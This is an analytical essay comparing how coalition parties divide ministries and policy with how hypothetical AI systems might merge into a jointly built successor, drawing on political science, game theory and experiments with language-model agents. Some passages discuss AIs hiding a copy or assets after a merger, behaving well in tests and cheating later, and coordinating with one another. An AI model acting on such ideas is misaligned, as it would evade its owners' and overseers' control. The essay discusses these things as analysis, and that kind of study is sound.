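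Better support comes from Cox's own tests, in which his model fits the data better than the usual straight line. The data also support the model's prediction that ministries will follow seats more closely where electoral rules encourage people to vote for individual candidates, presumably because members who win their own votes can more easily defy their leaders.

The interwar governments are harder to explain this way, because they divided almost as much of the cabinet equally among the parties as in proportion to their seats. The example would fit them only if factions mattered much less in those years than after the war, and someone would need to show that they did.

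The two theories are compatible. Cox's theory explains the small-party bonus, which Martin and Vanberg's simple model does not predict. Their model explains why a party short of ministries would get compensation that voters don't notice. Both theories imply that proportional shares depend on party leaders needing the support of people outside the negotiations.

### AIs without an audience

Two AIs that answer to nobody have no inattentive supporters to satisfy. In the earlier example, B would then lose nothing extra by getting less than half the ministries. Trading ministries for policy detail would bring no gain, and the parties might as well give A 64 percent of each good. Likewise, without such supporters, the VVD could have taken nine ministries instead of seven. If Martin and Vanberg are right, parties divide ministries proportionally partly for voters to see, and these AIs would have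 no reason to do the same.

Martin and Vanberg find that parties use influence over policy to compensate for the proportional division of ministries. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because influence over policy is the closest thing in a coalition to a weight. The finding therefore gives little support to weighting by contribution. It suggests that merging AIs would set weights by bargaining strength, which depends on what each could get without the deal. An AI with twice its partner's resources may have more than twice the bargaining strength, or no more than its partner.

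However, the hidden part of a coalition deal would not reliably indicate the size of the weights. In the example, A gets 85 percent of the policy detail only because it gave up ministries to help B with its voters. Without those voters, A would get 64 percent. A weak AI might therefore get a larger weight than a weak party's share of the policy detail suggests, even though it would lack the voters who protect the party's share of ministries.

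Cox's theory, by contrast, favours an equal split if each AI is a single agent with no factions, as does Carroll and Cox's model when there is no campaign. But Cox assumes that neither side has a structural advantage. That assumption fails if one AI could defeat the other in a war, an advantage that no party leader has.

### AIs with owners, users or many copies

AIs might also have to make deals that outsiders will approve. Suppose two companies of equal size each own an AI, and each company's directors must approve the merger. If the directors look only at the weights, they will miss concessions made through the scales on which the AIs measure utility. An AI that could hold out for a weight of 0.64 might accept 0.5 if the other agreed to a scale that multiplied the first AI's utilities by about 1.8. Both boards could then announce a merger of equals, although the merged AI would behave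 as if the weights were 0.64 and 0.36.

This works only if the directors can't see through it. If they had a capable and loyal AI to read the agreement for them, they would be more like Martin and Vanberg's attentive supporters, who judge the whole deal, and the AIs would gain little from weights that look equal.

Voters can punish a party years after it joins a coalition, but an owner whose AI has handed everything to an independent successor may have nothing left to punish. To influence the weights in the merged utility function, the owner would need a veto before the merger or some lasting control over the successor. Users could act more like voters if they could switch to a rival service and the successor still needed their business.

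Factions could also return if an AI runs as thousands of copies, each controlling some of its computers or money. If the copies all want the same thing and trust their negotiator, nobody has to offer them anything for their agreement. But if their goals have drifted apart, any group that could ruin the merger by withholding its resources would have to be given something in return for agreeing, as in Cox's model. Some of the weight in the merged utility function would then go to that group's own goals instead of the ones the AI started with.

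An AI that expected a concession for each of its factions would have a reason to create more. A party can't easily invent a credible faction, because it needs real members who are willing to rebel, but an AI might be able to copy itself with very little effort. Its partner would therefore do better to ignore the number of copies and consider how many resources each group could withhold. If a group needed a tenth of the combined resources to block the merger, an AI with twice its partner's resources could form about twice as many such groups. The weights might then be roughly proportional to resources, with extra weight for the weaker AI if each AI's central negotiator also had a veto.

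## Enforcing the deal: coalition partners and AIs compared

If a minister ignores a coalition agreement, the other parties can complain, retaliate or bring down the government, but no court will enforce the agreement. Each party therefore has to judge how far it can trust its partners to keep their promises once their ministers are in office, and it has reason to prefer benefits that don't depend on those promises. AIs that could make binding commitments would have a wider choice of benefits, because they could rely on each other's promises.

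### Why parties take payment in ministries

A cabinet can't decide everything collectively, so it leaves most policy to the responsible minister, who decides what to propose and can draw on the department's civil servants and information. Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle argued in the 1990s that ministers are too busy, and have too little access to one another's specialists, to interfere much outside their own departments. Their model of coalition bargaining treats each minister as a dictator over the department's policies. Martin and Vanberg (2005), in *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review*, find that the problems caused by delegating to ministers get worse on issues that divide the coalition. Ministers also have the most to gain from departing from the coalition agreement on those issues.

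Suppose environmental policy can range from 0, which the senior partner wants, to 10, which a green party wants, and the coalition agreement sets it at 5. If nobody can enforce the agreement, policy ends up at 0 under the senior partner's minister and at 10 under a green one, so the agreement is worth nothing to the greens and the ministry is worth 10 points. If the partners can prevent half of a minister's departure from the agreement, policy ends up at 2.5 or 7.5, and the ministry is worth 5 points. With perfect enforcement, policy is 5 whoever runs the ministry, and the greens would want the ministry only for the jobs and publicity.

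Ministries are therefore a sensible way to compensate a partner that doesn't trust promises, because the partner controls what it has received. But the government's policies may then be inconsistent. The political scientist Barnes argued in 2013 that left-wing labour ministers may expand welfare while right-wing finance ministers in the same government make taxes more regressive.

Parties also police one another. They write down the main policies before taking office, sometimes with a spending target for each ministry, which makes it easier to tell when a minister has departed from the deal. They appoint junior ministers to departments that another party runs so that someone inside can report back, a practice Michael Thies studied in 2001. *Beyond Portfolios*, a dissertation on how governments divide responsibilities among ministries, describes how a coalition can give two ministries overlapping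 responsibility for an issue and put different parties in charge of them, which helps ensure that both parties honour the compromise.

Parliament offers a further check. In some countries its committees match the ministries, hold hearings and question outside experts, and they can rewrite a minister's bill against the minister's wishes. These checks make a minister's drift from the coalition deal harder to hide and easier to reverse, though they do not make the deal binding.

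### Whether policy follows the minister or the compromise

Martin and Vanberg (2014), in *Parties and Policymaking in Multiparty Governments*, tested how well the policing works. They followed 1,109 government bills through parliament in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands over about twenty years from the early 1980s. Nobody has a good way to measure where a finished law lies between two parties' positions, so they counted how many articles of each bill parliament changed, added or deleted.

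They assumed that ministers first propose what their own parties want, partly to impress supporters. They took each party's position from surveys in which experts placed parties on 20-point scales, and defined the coalition's compromise as the average of the partners' positions, weighted by seats. (They also gave a party more weight on issues it cared about, which made almost no difference to the results.)

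If one party has two thirds of a coalition's seats and stands at 5 on taxation, and its partner has one third and stands at 14, the compromise is ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 14 = 8. A tax bill from the smaller party's minister starts 6 points from the compromise, and one from the larger party's minister starts 3 points away. If the compromise prevails, parliament should rewrite the smaller party's bill more heavily. If ministers are dictators, these distances shouldn't matter. A third theory holds that the party in the middle of parliament decides, so the distance that matters is between the minister and that party.

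Parliament changed bills more when the minister's party was further from the compromise. In an average bill of 24 articles, the expected number of changes rose from 5.4 when the minister was at the compromise to 8.1 when the minister was 4 points away. Distance from the middle party seemed to matter too, but its effect was no longer statistically significant once Martin and Vanberg controlled for distance from the compromise. Disagreement with the opposition had no significant effect.

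This is good evidence against ministerial dictatorship, at least in these three countries. Martin and Vanberg chose them because their parliaments have strong powers of review, so ministers elsewhere may drift further. Their later study, *Coalition government, legislative institutions, and public policy in parliamentary democracies* (2020), starts from the idea that policy should reflect a compromise where institutions allow credible enforcement. Article counts are also a poor measure of how important the changes were, and ministers make many decisions that never go before parliament.

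Weak enforcement of policy promises can explain only part of why coalition parties want ministries. If it were the only reason, parties would care less about ministries in countries with strong parliaments. But Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, which have strong parliaments, are among the West European countries where parties divide ministries roughly in proportion to their seats. Parties may also want ministries so they can show voters a success.

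The study also provides the closest thing to direct evidence about weights in the coalition record. Martin and Vanberg recalculated the compromise using weights based on the parties' bargaining power instead of their seats. Both versions predicted that parliament would change a bill more the further it was from the compromise, but the seat weights fit significantly better. If a party's dissatisfaction grows with the square of its distance from the policy, the seat-weighted average is exactly the policy a government would choose if it maximised the sum of the parties' utilities, weighted by seats.

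This supports the analogy with merging AIs, but only weakly, because the study compared just two sets of weights and didn't estimate which weights fit best. The finding is also in some tension with Martin and Vanberg's evidence of hidden rewards for bargaining power. Parties usually sit on parliamentary committees in proportion to their seats, so the policing itself may favour large parties, and a merged AI would have no such committees.

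### What binding would change

An example from the online discussion of Dai's 2019 post shows how much can depend on enforcement. Two countries, A and B, both know that A would have a 0.9 probability of conquering B in a war, and that fighting would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over B unless it comes up ten. The odds are the same, and each country saves $1 trillion.

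If nobody can enforce the result, A will attack anyway after losing the roll. B's chance of being conquered is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B would do better to refuse the die and fight. B could instead surrender in return for compensation, but A could take the compensation back once it was in charge.

The example leaves out what the winner gains. Suppose it gets everything the two countries own, worth $20 trillion. War then gives A an expected 0.9 × 20 − 1 = $17 trillion and B an expected 0.1 × 20 − 1 = $1 trillion, while rolling the die gives them an expected $18 trillion and $2 trillion. But if either country loses the roll, it has nothing and would rather fight than accept the result. The figure of 0.99 is therefore too high, because it assumes that B would honour a losing roll. If neither side is bound by the result, there will be a war whichever side loses the roll.

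Dividing the territory works much better. If A takes territory worth $18 trillion and B keeps $2 trillion, each has more than it could expect from war. Neither has a reason to attack as long as the odds and costs of war don't change. This is true of any division that gives A between $17 trillion and $19 trillion. So rivals that can't bind themselves might well divide territory roughly in line with their power. The result would resemble Gamson's law, but it would come from the threat of war rather than from voters or future elections.

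The peace lasts only because both sides could still fight, so both have to maintain armies. They also can't easily share anything that works best under a single owner. A merger would remove both problems, but the founders would receive weights in the successor's utility function instead of territory. Territory resembles a ministry because the recipient controls it, while a weight resembles a promise about policy because a founder that has handed over its assets depends on what the successor does with them. With a binding commitment, AIs could accept weights and would not need to divide territory. Without one, a weak AI would be foolish to give up territory it can defend in exchange for a weight.

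### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists have a precise model of how software might make a promise credible. It starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

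In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game so that each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the switcher gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing programs alone.

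CliqueBot is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will both defect if one of them contains an extra space. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, below a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. No program can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

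It isn't obvious what happens when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, since each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that both cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. The argument relies on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, and goes roughly like this:

1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
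2. If a short enough proof of P exists, each program will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
3. The proof system can prove step 2 for itself.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

A more trusting program can be exploited. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when it meets DupocBot, it cooperates and DupocBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in either program produces the other, so the two must make opposite choices. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. An AI that agreed to merge unless it could prove its partner would cheat might be exploited in the same way.

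Program equilibrium shows that agents can make credible promises without a court or a future relationship, but not which promises they will make. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and in a bargaining game a pair of programs could enforce a 60/40 division as easily as an equal one. AIs that could bind themselves this way would still need some other reason to choose weights proportional to power.

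The model also assumes that each program can read the other's real code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if either player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, reading code makes no difference to which outcomes can be equilibria (if players don't randomise). In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. Testing an AI from the outside has this weakness, because an AI that can tell a test from the real thing can behave well in every test and cheat later.

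Modern AIs aren't short programs that anyone can analyse line by line. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes the practical obstacles to program equilibrium and uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code. An approximate reading might be enough for a small trade, but it is a risky basis for an AI to give up its independence.

### Checking a jointly built successor

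An AI that inspects its partner's code also has to know that the partner is really running that code. Dai thought that building a new AI together would avoid much of this difficulty. He gave no detailed argument, but the idea is plausible because the builders can choose a design that is easy to inspect, watch each other assemble it, and refuse to switch it on until both are satisfied. An existing AI may be far too complicated to inspect and may have prepared for the inspection.

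One objection is that the founders may have no explicit utility functions to put into the successor. Their goals might be scattered through a neural network in a form nobody can write down. People who expect mergers have several replies. The founders could find the parts of their networks that encode their goals and have the successor maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If some AIs couldn't do this, others with more separable goals might merge and outcompete them. Or the founders could build a successor with compromise values without writing those values as a formula, a little like two parents raising a child.

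The parental version might produce a successor that both founders could accept, but it wouldn't give them precise weights. Even the weighted-average version requires the founders to understand each other's goals well enough to agree on a scale. The argument from competition is weaker still, because an AI that accepts its partners' cooperation and then cheats could outcompete honest ones unless they can reliably exclude it.

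A minister has one body and can't easily hide from the government, but an AI could hand everything to the successor while a hidden copy with its original goals kept running on a rented computer. A copy with no resources might not be able to do much against a successor that owned nearly everything and could hunt for it. It would be more dangerous if it knew of a flaw in the successor's design or had kept some assets.

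Whether an AI would want to hide assets depends on how the founders set the weights. Suppose two AIs have 50 units of resources each. Merging makes pooled resources 20 percent more productive, and the successor divides them between the founders' goals in proportion to the goals' weights. One AI considers hiding 10 units for its own use.

| How the founders set weights | Resources for its goal if it hands over everything | Resources for its goal if it hides 10 units |
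|---|---|---|
| Equally | 60 | 64 |
| In proportion to what each hands over | 60 | 58 |

With equal weights, the AI keeps the hidden 10 units and gets half of the 108 that the other 90 have grown into. With proportional weights, hiding the 10 units cuts its weight from 50 to about 44 percent, so it loses more than it gains. Founders that couldn't search each other thoroughly would therefore have a reason to reward contributions, even though neither answers to voters. The rule wouldn't deter an AI that planned to use the hidden resources to seize control of the successor. It would also reward the assets an AI hands over, which is different from rewarding its ability to win a war.

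Dai worries that the last two blocs would have no third party to verify their deal. This is less serious if they build a successor instead of rewriting themselves, because they can check the successor without help. They would still have to transfer their assets to it, and whichever bloc went first could be exploited by the other, but they could reduce this risk by transferring in small instalments. Under the proportional rule in the table, each unit a bloc transfers does more for its goal than a unit it keeps, so neither would have a reason to stop halfway. The exception is a bloc that could use its remaining assets to seize what the other had already transferred, and with only two blocs left, nobody else could stop it.

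### What current AI agents do

Nobody has tested a merger, but researchers have tested some of the abilities it would require. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to read 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent after they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

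Newer models would probably do better, but these programs were tiny compared with an AI. A 12 percent error rate would be tolerable in a series of small trades but alarming in an irreversible merger.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read their opponents' code. Over ten rounds, the agents revised their programs after seeing the opponent's previous version. The programs read the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the agents came to rely on earlier play. In simulations of which types of agent would spread, cooperative and deceptive agents could both persist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but agents told only to maximise their own score took over in a more complicated coin-collecting game. Agents that can read each other's code therefore won't necessarily use that ability to support cooperation.

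Contracts have had clearer benefits. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical language models played a board game in which crossing a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. Each player starts with chips mostly of one colour, so it may need its partner to spend chips on its behalf. Without contracts, players could promise to do this, but the promises weren't binding. Across six models, players failed to keep 32 percent of the promises that fell due, with rates from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model. Some of these failures occurred because a player had run out of chips.

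When the players could sign contracts that the game's software enforced, their combined score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61 percent of the time without a contract, 79 percent with a contract written as code, but only 46 percent with one written in ordinary language. Players with an ordinary-language contract often seemed to think it covered everything they needed, and made too few further trades.

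The currency also affected the division. In some games one player could finish alone while the other needed help. When these players negotiated over which squares to pay for, they still promised each other an equal number of squares in 49 percent of cases. When they negotiated over points, the deals were much more lopsided, and in 39 percent of cases only one player was to receive any points. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player may not have seen how to exploit its position when bargaining over squares.

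Squares are a bit like ministries, and points a bit like weights, so AIs that compensated each other with weights might also strike more unequal deals than we would expect from the coalition record. This is only tentative evidence, because the models were fairly weak and the contracts differed in other ways.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. A mediator is a third party that chooses on behalf of players who delegate to it, following a plan they have seen in advance. A contract makes players pay each other depending on what they do. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The table shows the average score on a scale from 0 percent (everyone defects) to 100 percent (everyone cooperates). The last column gives results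 for a simulated population in which better-scoring models gradually replace the others.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation with changing partners | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators did best at first, but repeated play almost caught up without any binding device. Outside such games, AI agents also coordinated without a binding device in the 2026 incidents cited by Duclaux and colleagues, which METR described in August that year. Binding commitment may therefore matter less for everyday cooperation than for a deal in which one side gives up its ability to respond.

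In both contract experiments, the researchers' software carried out the agreements. The results show that language models can negotiate useful contracts when they have an outside enforcer, which coalition parties lack. They don't show that AIs could bind themselves without one. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that repeated play, mediators and contracts can each support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, as long as, in the case of repeated play, the game is likely enough to continue. Like program equilibrium, these arrangements don't determine how the players divide the gains.

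### When a commitment might fail

AIs may end up with commitments that are more reliable than a coalition agreement but still not certain to hold. In the earlier example, war would give the stronger AI 48 percent of the original resources and the weaker one 32 percent. A merger would preserve all the resources and promise the weaker AI a share of them, but if the commitment failed, the stronger AI would take everything. If utilities are linear in resources, the weaker AI needs a promised share of at least 32 percent divided by the probability that the commitment holds.

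| Probability that the commitment holds | Smallest promised share the weaker AI would accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 32% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 50% | 64% |
| Below 32% | No promise is enough |

The weaker AI would expect to do no better with a promise of 64 percent than by going to war, even though an outsider might see the promise as a generous small-party bonus. Unreliable enforcement can therefore produce something that looks like the human pattern, or even exaggerates it, without making the weaker side better off.

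The weaker AI could ask for part of its share as resources that it controls and can defend. If the commitment has an even chance of holding and the AI keeps 20 percent of the resources this way, it needs a promise of only another 24 percent to have an expected share of 32 percent (20 + 0.5 × 24 = 32). Coalition parties do something similar when they accept a policy agreement but also insist on running some of the ministries.

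A complete merger, in which each party receives only a weight in the merged utility function and keeps no military force, needs a commitment that is almost certain to hold. So does a lottery in which the loser gets nothing. Contracts for limited projects, cooperation in repeated dealings, and a division of territory that neither side would gain by attacking can all survive with much weaker commitment. An AI whose goal needs only a tiny amount of resources may not need much commitment either. It could keep that amount for itself, and if the amount was small enough, a rival would lose more than it gained by taking it by force.

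## Exit, renegotiation and changes in power

A coalition's division of ministries lasts only while every partner would rather stay than leave. A party's exit option is what it can get by leaving a deal already in force, and it keeps changing with polls, scandals and new leaders. Parties know this when they divide the ministries, so the right to leave can affect how they divide them even if no party ever leaves. AIs that had merged completely would no longer have that right.

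### Leaving, renegotiating or facing the voters

A party that becomes unhappy with its share can ask for better terms, join another coalition or push for an early election. All three have happened in Iceland in recent years.

In January 2009, a few months after Iceland's banks collapsed, the Social Democratic Alliance demanded the office of prime minister from its coalition partner, the Independence Party. The prime minister told parliament that the parties did not disagree on principle, but that the demand was not part of their coalition platform and was unacceptable (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Formally Tenders Government's Resignation*, 2009). The government resigned, and within days the Social Democrats were leading a new one with the Left-Greens.

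In April 2024, Iceland's Left-Green prime minister left office to run for president. The blog post *Why a Three-Party Government is So Complicated?* (bjornlevi, 2024) reports that the three governing parties then had to renegotiate who would lead them, and that the president refused to allow an attempt to hold an election in May. The same parties formed another government under the leader of the Independence Party, but it lasted six months. In October, the president decided to call an election, and the outgoing ministers handled day-to-day administration in the meantime (Iceland Monitor, *Dissolves parliament and calls for elections*, 2024). All three parties lost seats, and the Left-Greens lost all of theirs.

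Lupia and Strøm (1995), in *Coalition Termination and the Strategic Timing of Parliamentary Elections*, model how parties choose among these options. A party that is doing well in the polls may not want an election, because it can use the threat of one to get more from its partners.

Suppose parties A and B expect benefits worth 100 from governing together for the rest of the term, and their agreement gives A 60 and B 40. B then rises in the polls. After allowing for campaign costs and the risk of ending up in opposition, B values an early election at 50 and A values it at 30. B now prefers an election to the existing deal, but the partners together expect only 80 from an election, so both can do better with a new deal that gives B between 50 and 70. An early election appeals to both only if they expect to gain at the opposition's expense, or if so little of the term remains that they give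 up almost nothing by ending it. In data from 15 countries, early elections do become more likely as the next compulsory one approaches.

The Icelandic election of 2024 fits this only loosely. Partners who all expect to lose votes have good reason to stay together, but these three split up. They had less than a year of their term left, so they had less to lose by splitting, but they may also have been tired of governing together.

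### Paying a partner to stay

If a junior partner might leave later, the formateur can give it extra ministries at the start to make leaving less tempting. Shane Martin's *Bargaining in Legislatures, Portfolio Allocation, and the Electoral Costs of Governing* attributes this explanation of the small-party bonus to an unpublished 2015 paper by Indridi Indridason. Sona Golder and Jacquelyn Thomas made a similar argument in 2014 about votes of no confidence, which let a small partner help bring down the government.

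It makes sense for the formateur to give its junior partner a generous share at the start only if reopening the deal later would be difficult or might fail, as it did in Iceland in 2009. Otherwise, it could offer a modest share and raise it if the partner got a better offer. Suppose the formateur can keep 70 percent of the ministries by giving its partner 30, but the partner might then get a better offer and leave, in which case the formateur ends up with the equivalent of 20 percent. If it gives the partner 45 percent at the start, the partner always stays and the formateur keeps 55. The generous deal is better for the formateur on average if the partner's chance of leaving under the modest one is above 30 percent.

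If this explanation is right, junior partners should get less where governments are harder to bring down. Rasch, Forum and Bucur tested this in *Portfolio Allocation in Parliamentary Governments*, using 569 coalition governments in 30 democracies between 1945 and 2014. They separated countries where a majority of those voting can remove the cabinet from countries where removal takes more than half of all members. They made the same distinction for the vote that installs a new government. To avoid mistaking rounding for favouritism, they used a standard seat-allocation formula to calculate how many whole ministries each party was due. About 58 percent of parties got more or fewer than that, usually by a single ministry.

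Formateurs did better where an absolute majority was required, and the bias towards small parties was about 4 percent smaller where both votes required one. This fits earlier findings from presidential systems, where parliament usually can't remove the government and the formateur tends to get more than its proportional share.

Countries with similar rules also tend to be neighbours with similar party systems, so comparing countries can't isolate the effect of the rules. Belgium and Israel are more useful because both changed their rules. The last column of the next table shows the share of ministries that a party of that size would get on Martin and Vanberg's standard straight line.

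| Average for formateur parties | Share of coalition's seats | Share of ministries | Share predicted from size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium before the 1993 reform | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Belgium after the reform | 27% | 29% | 28% |
| Israel, 1948–1996 | 69% | 66% | 61% |
| Israel, 1996–2003 | 39% | 52% | 38% |
| Israel since 2003 | 47% | 54% | 44% |

Both countries made cabinets harder to remove, and in both the formateur went from getting less than its proportional share to more. Rasch and colleagues take this as support for their theory. But formateurs also became much smaller, and smaller parties tend to get more than their share anyway. Going by the last column, size explains a little under half of the change in Belgium and about two fifths of the change in Israel. Israel also elected its prime ministers directly between 1996 and 2003, which strengthened them for reasons unrelated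 to removal. The paper is a draft whose analysis still needs updating, so this is moderate evidence that the right to leave produces some of the small-party bonus. A founder that can't leave a merger would have no claim to that part of the bonus.

### How shares move when partners can leave

Economists have a general theory of limited commitment, in which a deal holds only while everyone prefers it to leaving. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall (1988) applied it to employers who promise workers steady wages when either side can leave for the open market. Narayana Kocherlakota (1996) studied people with unpredictable incomes who help each other through bad years. Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul (2000) applied similar ideas to two political parties that take turns in power. The party in power could keep everything, but it shares because it expects the other to share later.

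All three settings have much the same solution. The parties dislike fluctuations, so they keep their shares constant for as long as they can. When someone's exit option becomes better than its share, the others raise that share just enough to make it stay. With two parties dividing a total of 1, a simplified version is:

B's new share = B's old share, raised to B's exit option if it is below that, or lowered to 1 minus A's exit option if it is above that

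Take a coalition in which A starts with 0.70 and B with 0.30.

| What happens | A's exit option | B's exit option | A and B under limited commitment | A and B under full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They sign the deal | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| B gets a better outside offer | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| The offer disappears | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
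| A becomes stronger | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| Both have good offers | 0.60 | 0.45 | The deal ends | 0.70 and 0.30 |

B keeps its 0.45 after the outside offer has gone, because A cannot take it back until A's own exit option improves. Shares in an old partnership may therefore reflect how strong the partners once were, whereas under full commitment they reflect only the original agreement.

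The real models are more complicated because a party compares its whole future inside the deal with its whole future outside. It may accept less than its exit option for a while if it expects to do better later. Economists can also describe the solution with weights instead of shares. The partners maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, and they raise a party's weight only when it would otherwise leave. People usually imagine a merger with constant weights, but this is a special case in which nobody can leave or nobody ever wants to.

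### Why longer deals are harder to reach

The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that an agreement is easier to enforce when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because they have more to lose by cheating. But each side will also live with the terms for longer, which makes it worth holding out for better ones, and this can stop them from reaching an agreement.

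For example, suppose a deal would produce 10 units a year until a fixed date, and one side can have 4 of them a year if it signs today. If it holds out for a year, it has an even chance of getting 6 a year instead, and otherwise it settles for 4. With two years to go, signing brings 8 units and holding out brings an average of 5. With twenty years to go, the figures are 80 and 95. Holding out is better on average whenever the end date is more than five years away, and if both sides reason this way, neither signs.

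A merger lasts about as long as any deal can. It would get little of the benefit Fearon describes, because its founders would rely on the successor's design to enforce the terms rather than on the fear of losing future cooperation. AIs might therefore haggle over a merger for a very long time, especially if they are patient. They might finish sooner if waiting is dangerous, or if each can see how long the other is prepared to hold out, since Fearon's problem depends on each side thinking the other may give in first.

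Coalition parties lower the stakes by agreeing terms that last a few years at most, but renegotiation has drawbacks too. Baron, Diermeier and Fong (2007), in *Policy Dynamics and Inefficiency in a Parliamentary Democracy with Proportional Representation*, model three parties that can't commit to future actions and must bargain again after the next election. The policy a government chooses today is the starting point for that later bargain, so the formateur has a reason to choose a more extreme policy than it would otherwise want, to weaken its rivals' position. This can produce a policy that every party would like to change, and the policies get more extreme as the parties become more patient. Two AIs that merged permanently would avoid this inefficiency because they would have no later bargain to prepare for.

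### Pricing future power at signing

If nobody can reopen the deal, a party that expects to become stronger has to ask for its reward when it signs. Coalition parties do something similar when they ask for extra ministries because they expect to lose votes by governing. In Shane Martin's model, a party that values the lost votes at 10 and discounts the next election by 40 percent needs ministries worth at least 6. He tested the idea in an experiment in which Irish legislators, some of whom had read about the electoral consequences of governing, divided cabinet seats between parties. They gave more seats to a party that stood to lose votes.

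AIs would have to look much further ahead. Suppose B has 30 percent of the power today and both AIs know that it will eventually have 60 percent. They will use a tenth of their total resources before the change and the rest after it. If they always divided resources in proportion to current power, B would get 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 60 = 57 percent overall. B could therefore ask for 57 percent in a permanent merger, even though A is more than twice as strong when they sign.

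A can counter this by attacking while B is still weak. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources and A would have a 70 percent chance of winning, A can expect to get 56 percent of the original resources by fighting now, so it will reject any merger that gives B more than 44 percent. B's future power therefore improves its bargaining position only to the extent that B could survive long enough to use it.

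B is still better off with a permanent deal than with one it could reopen. Without binding commitment, B would demand 60 percent of the later resources once it was the stronger side. Even if it gave A all the early resources in return, A would get only 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 percent, which is less than it expects from war. A would attack, although both sides would prefer a merger that gave B 40 percent and could never be changed. (Fearon had described this problem in 1995 as one of the main ways in which rational states can end up at war.)

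None of these figures is proportional to the AIs' current power. A coalition party with growing support can accept a proportional share today and ask for more after the next election, but an AI that enters a permanent merger can't ask for more later. Weights that matched current power would therefore be a bad deal for whichever AI's power was growing faster.

### Whether a merger would stay closed

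Once the founders have handed over everything, they have nothing left to bargain with, so there is a fairly strong case for ruling out renegotiation. The successor also has no reason to change its weights, because it evaluates every plan by its current compromise function, and a successor with different weights would usually score worse on that function.

Before that point, the founders are in the same position as coalition partners. A founder that has transferred half its assets can still withdraw, and it can demand better terms if its rival has a setback during the transfer. Founders that keep some resources in reserve in case the successor malfunctions can also withdraw or renegotiate.

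A newcomer is less of a threat to the original terms of a merger than to those of a coalition. If the successor has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and merges with an equally powerful stranger on equal terms, the three goals might get weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, assuming that everyone uses the same scale. Both original goals count for less, but the first still counts for one and a half times as much as the second. When a coalition takes in another party, the balance between the old partners isn't guaranteed to last, because the newcomer may let one of them govern without the other.

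### Weights that shift with the evidence

Weights can also change without anyone renegotiating. Harsanyi's theorem requires that the parties share the same beliefs, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what replaces it when their beliefs differ. In their example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it is red and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green.

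If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

No fixed weights can produce this plan, because with roughly equal weights the robot always halves the cake, and with very unequal weights it always favours the same person. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto optimal robot must instead use each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, and multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot has since observed.

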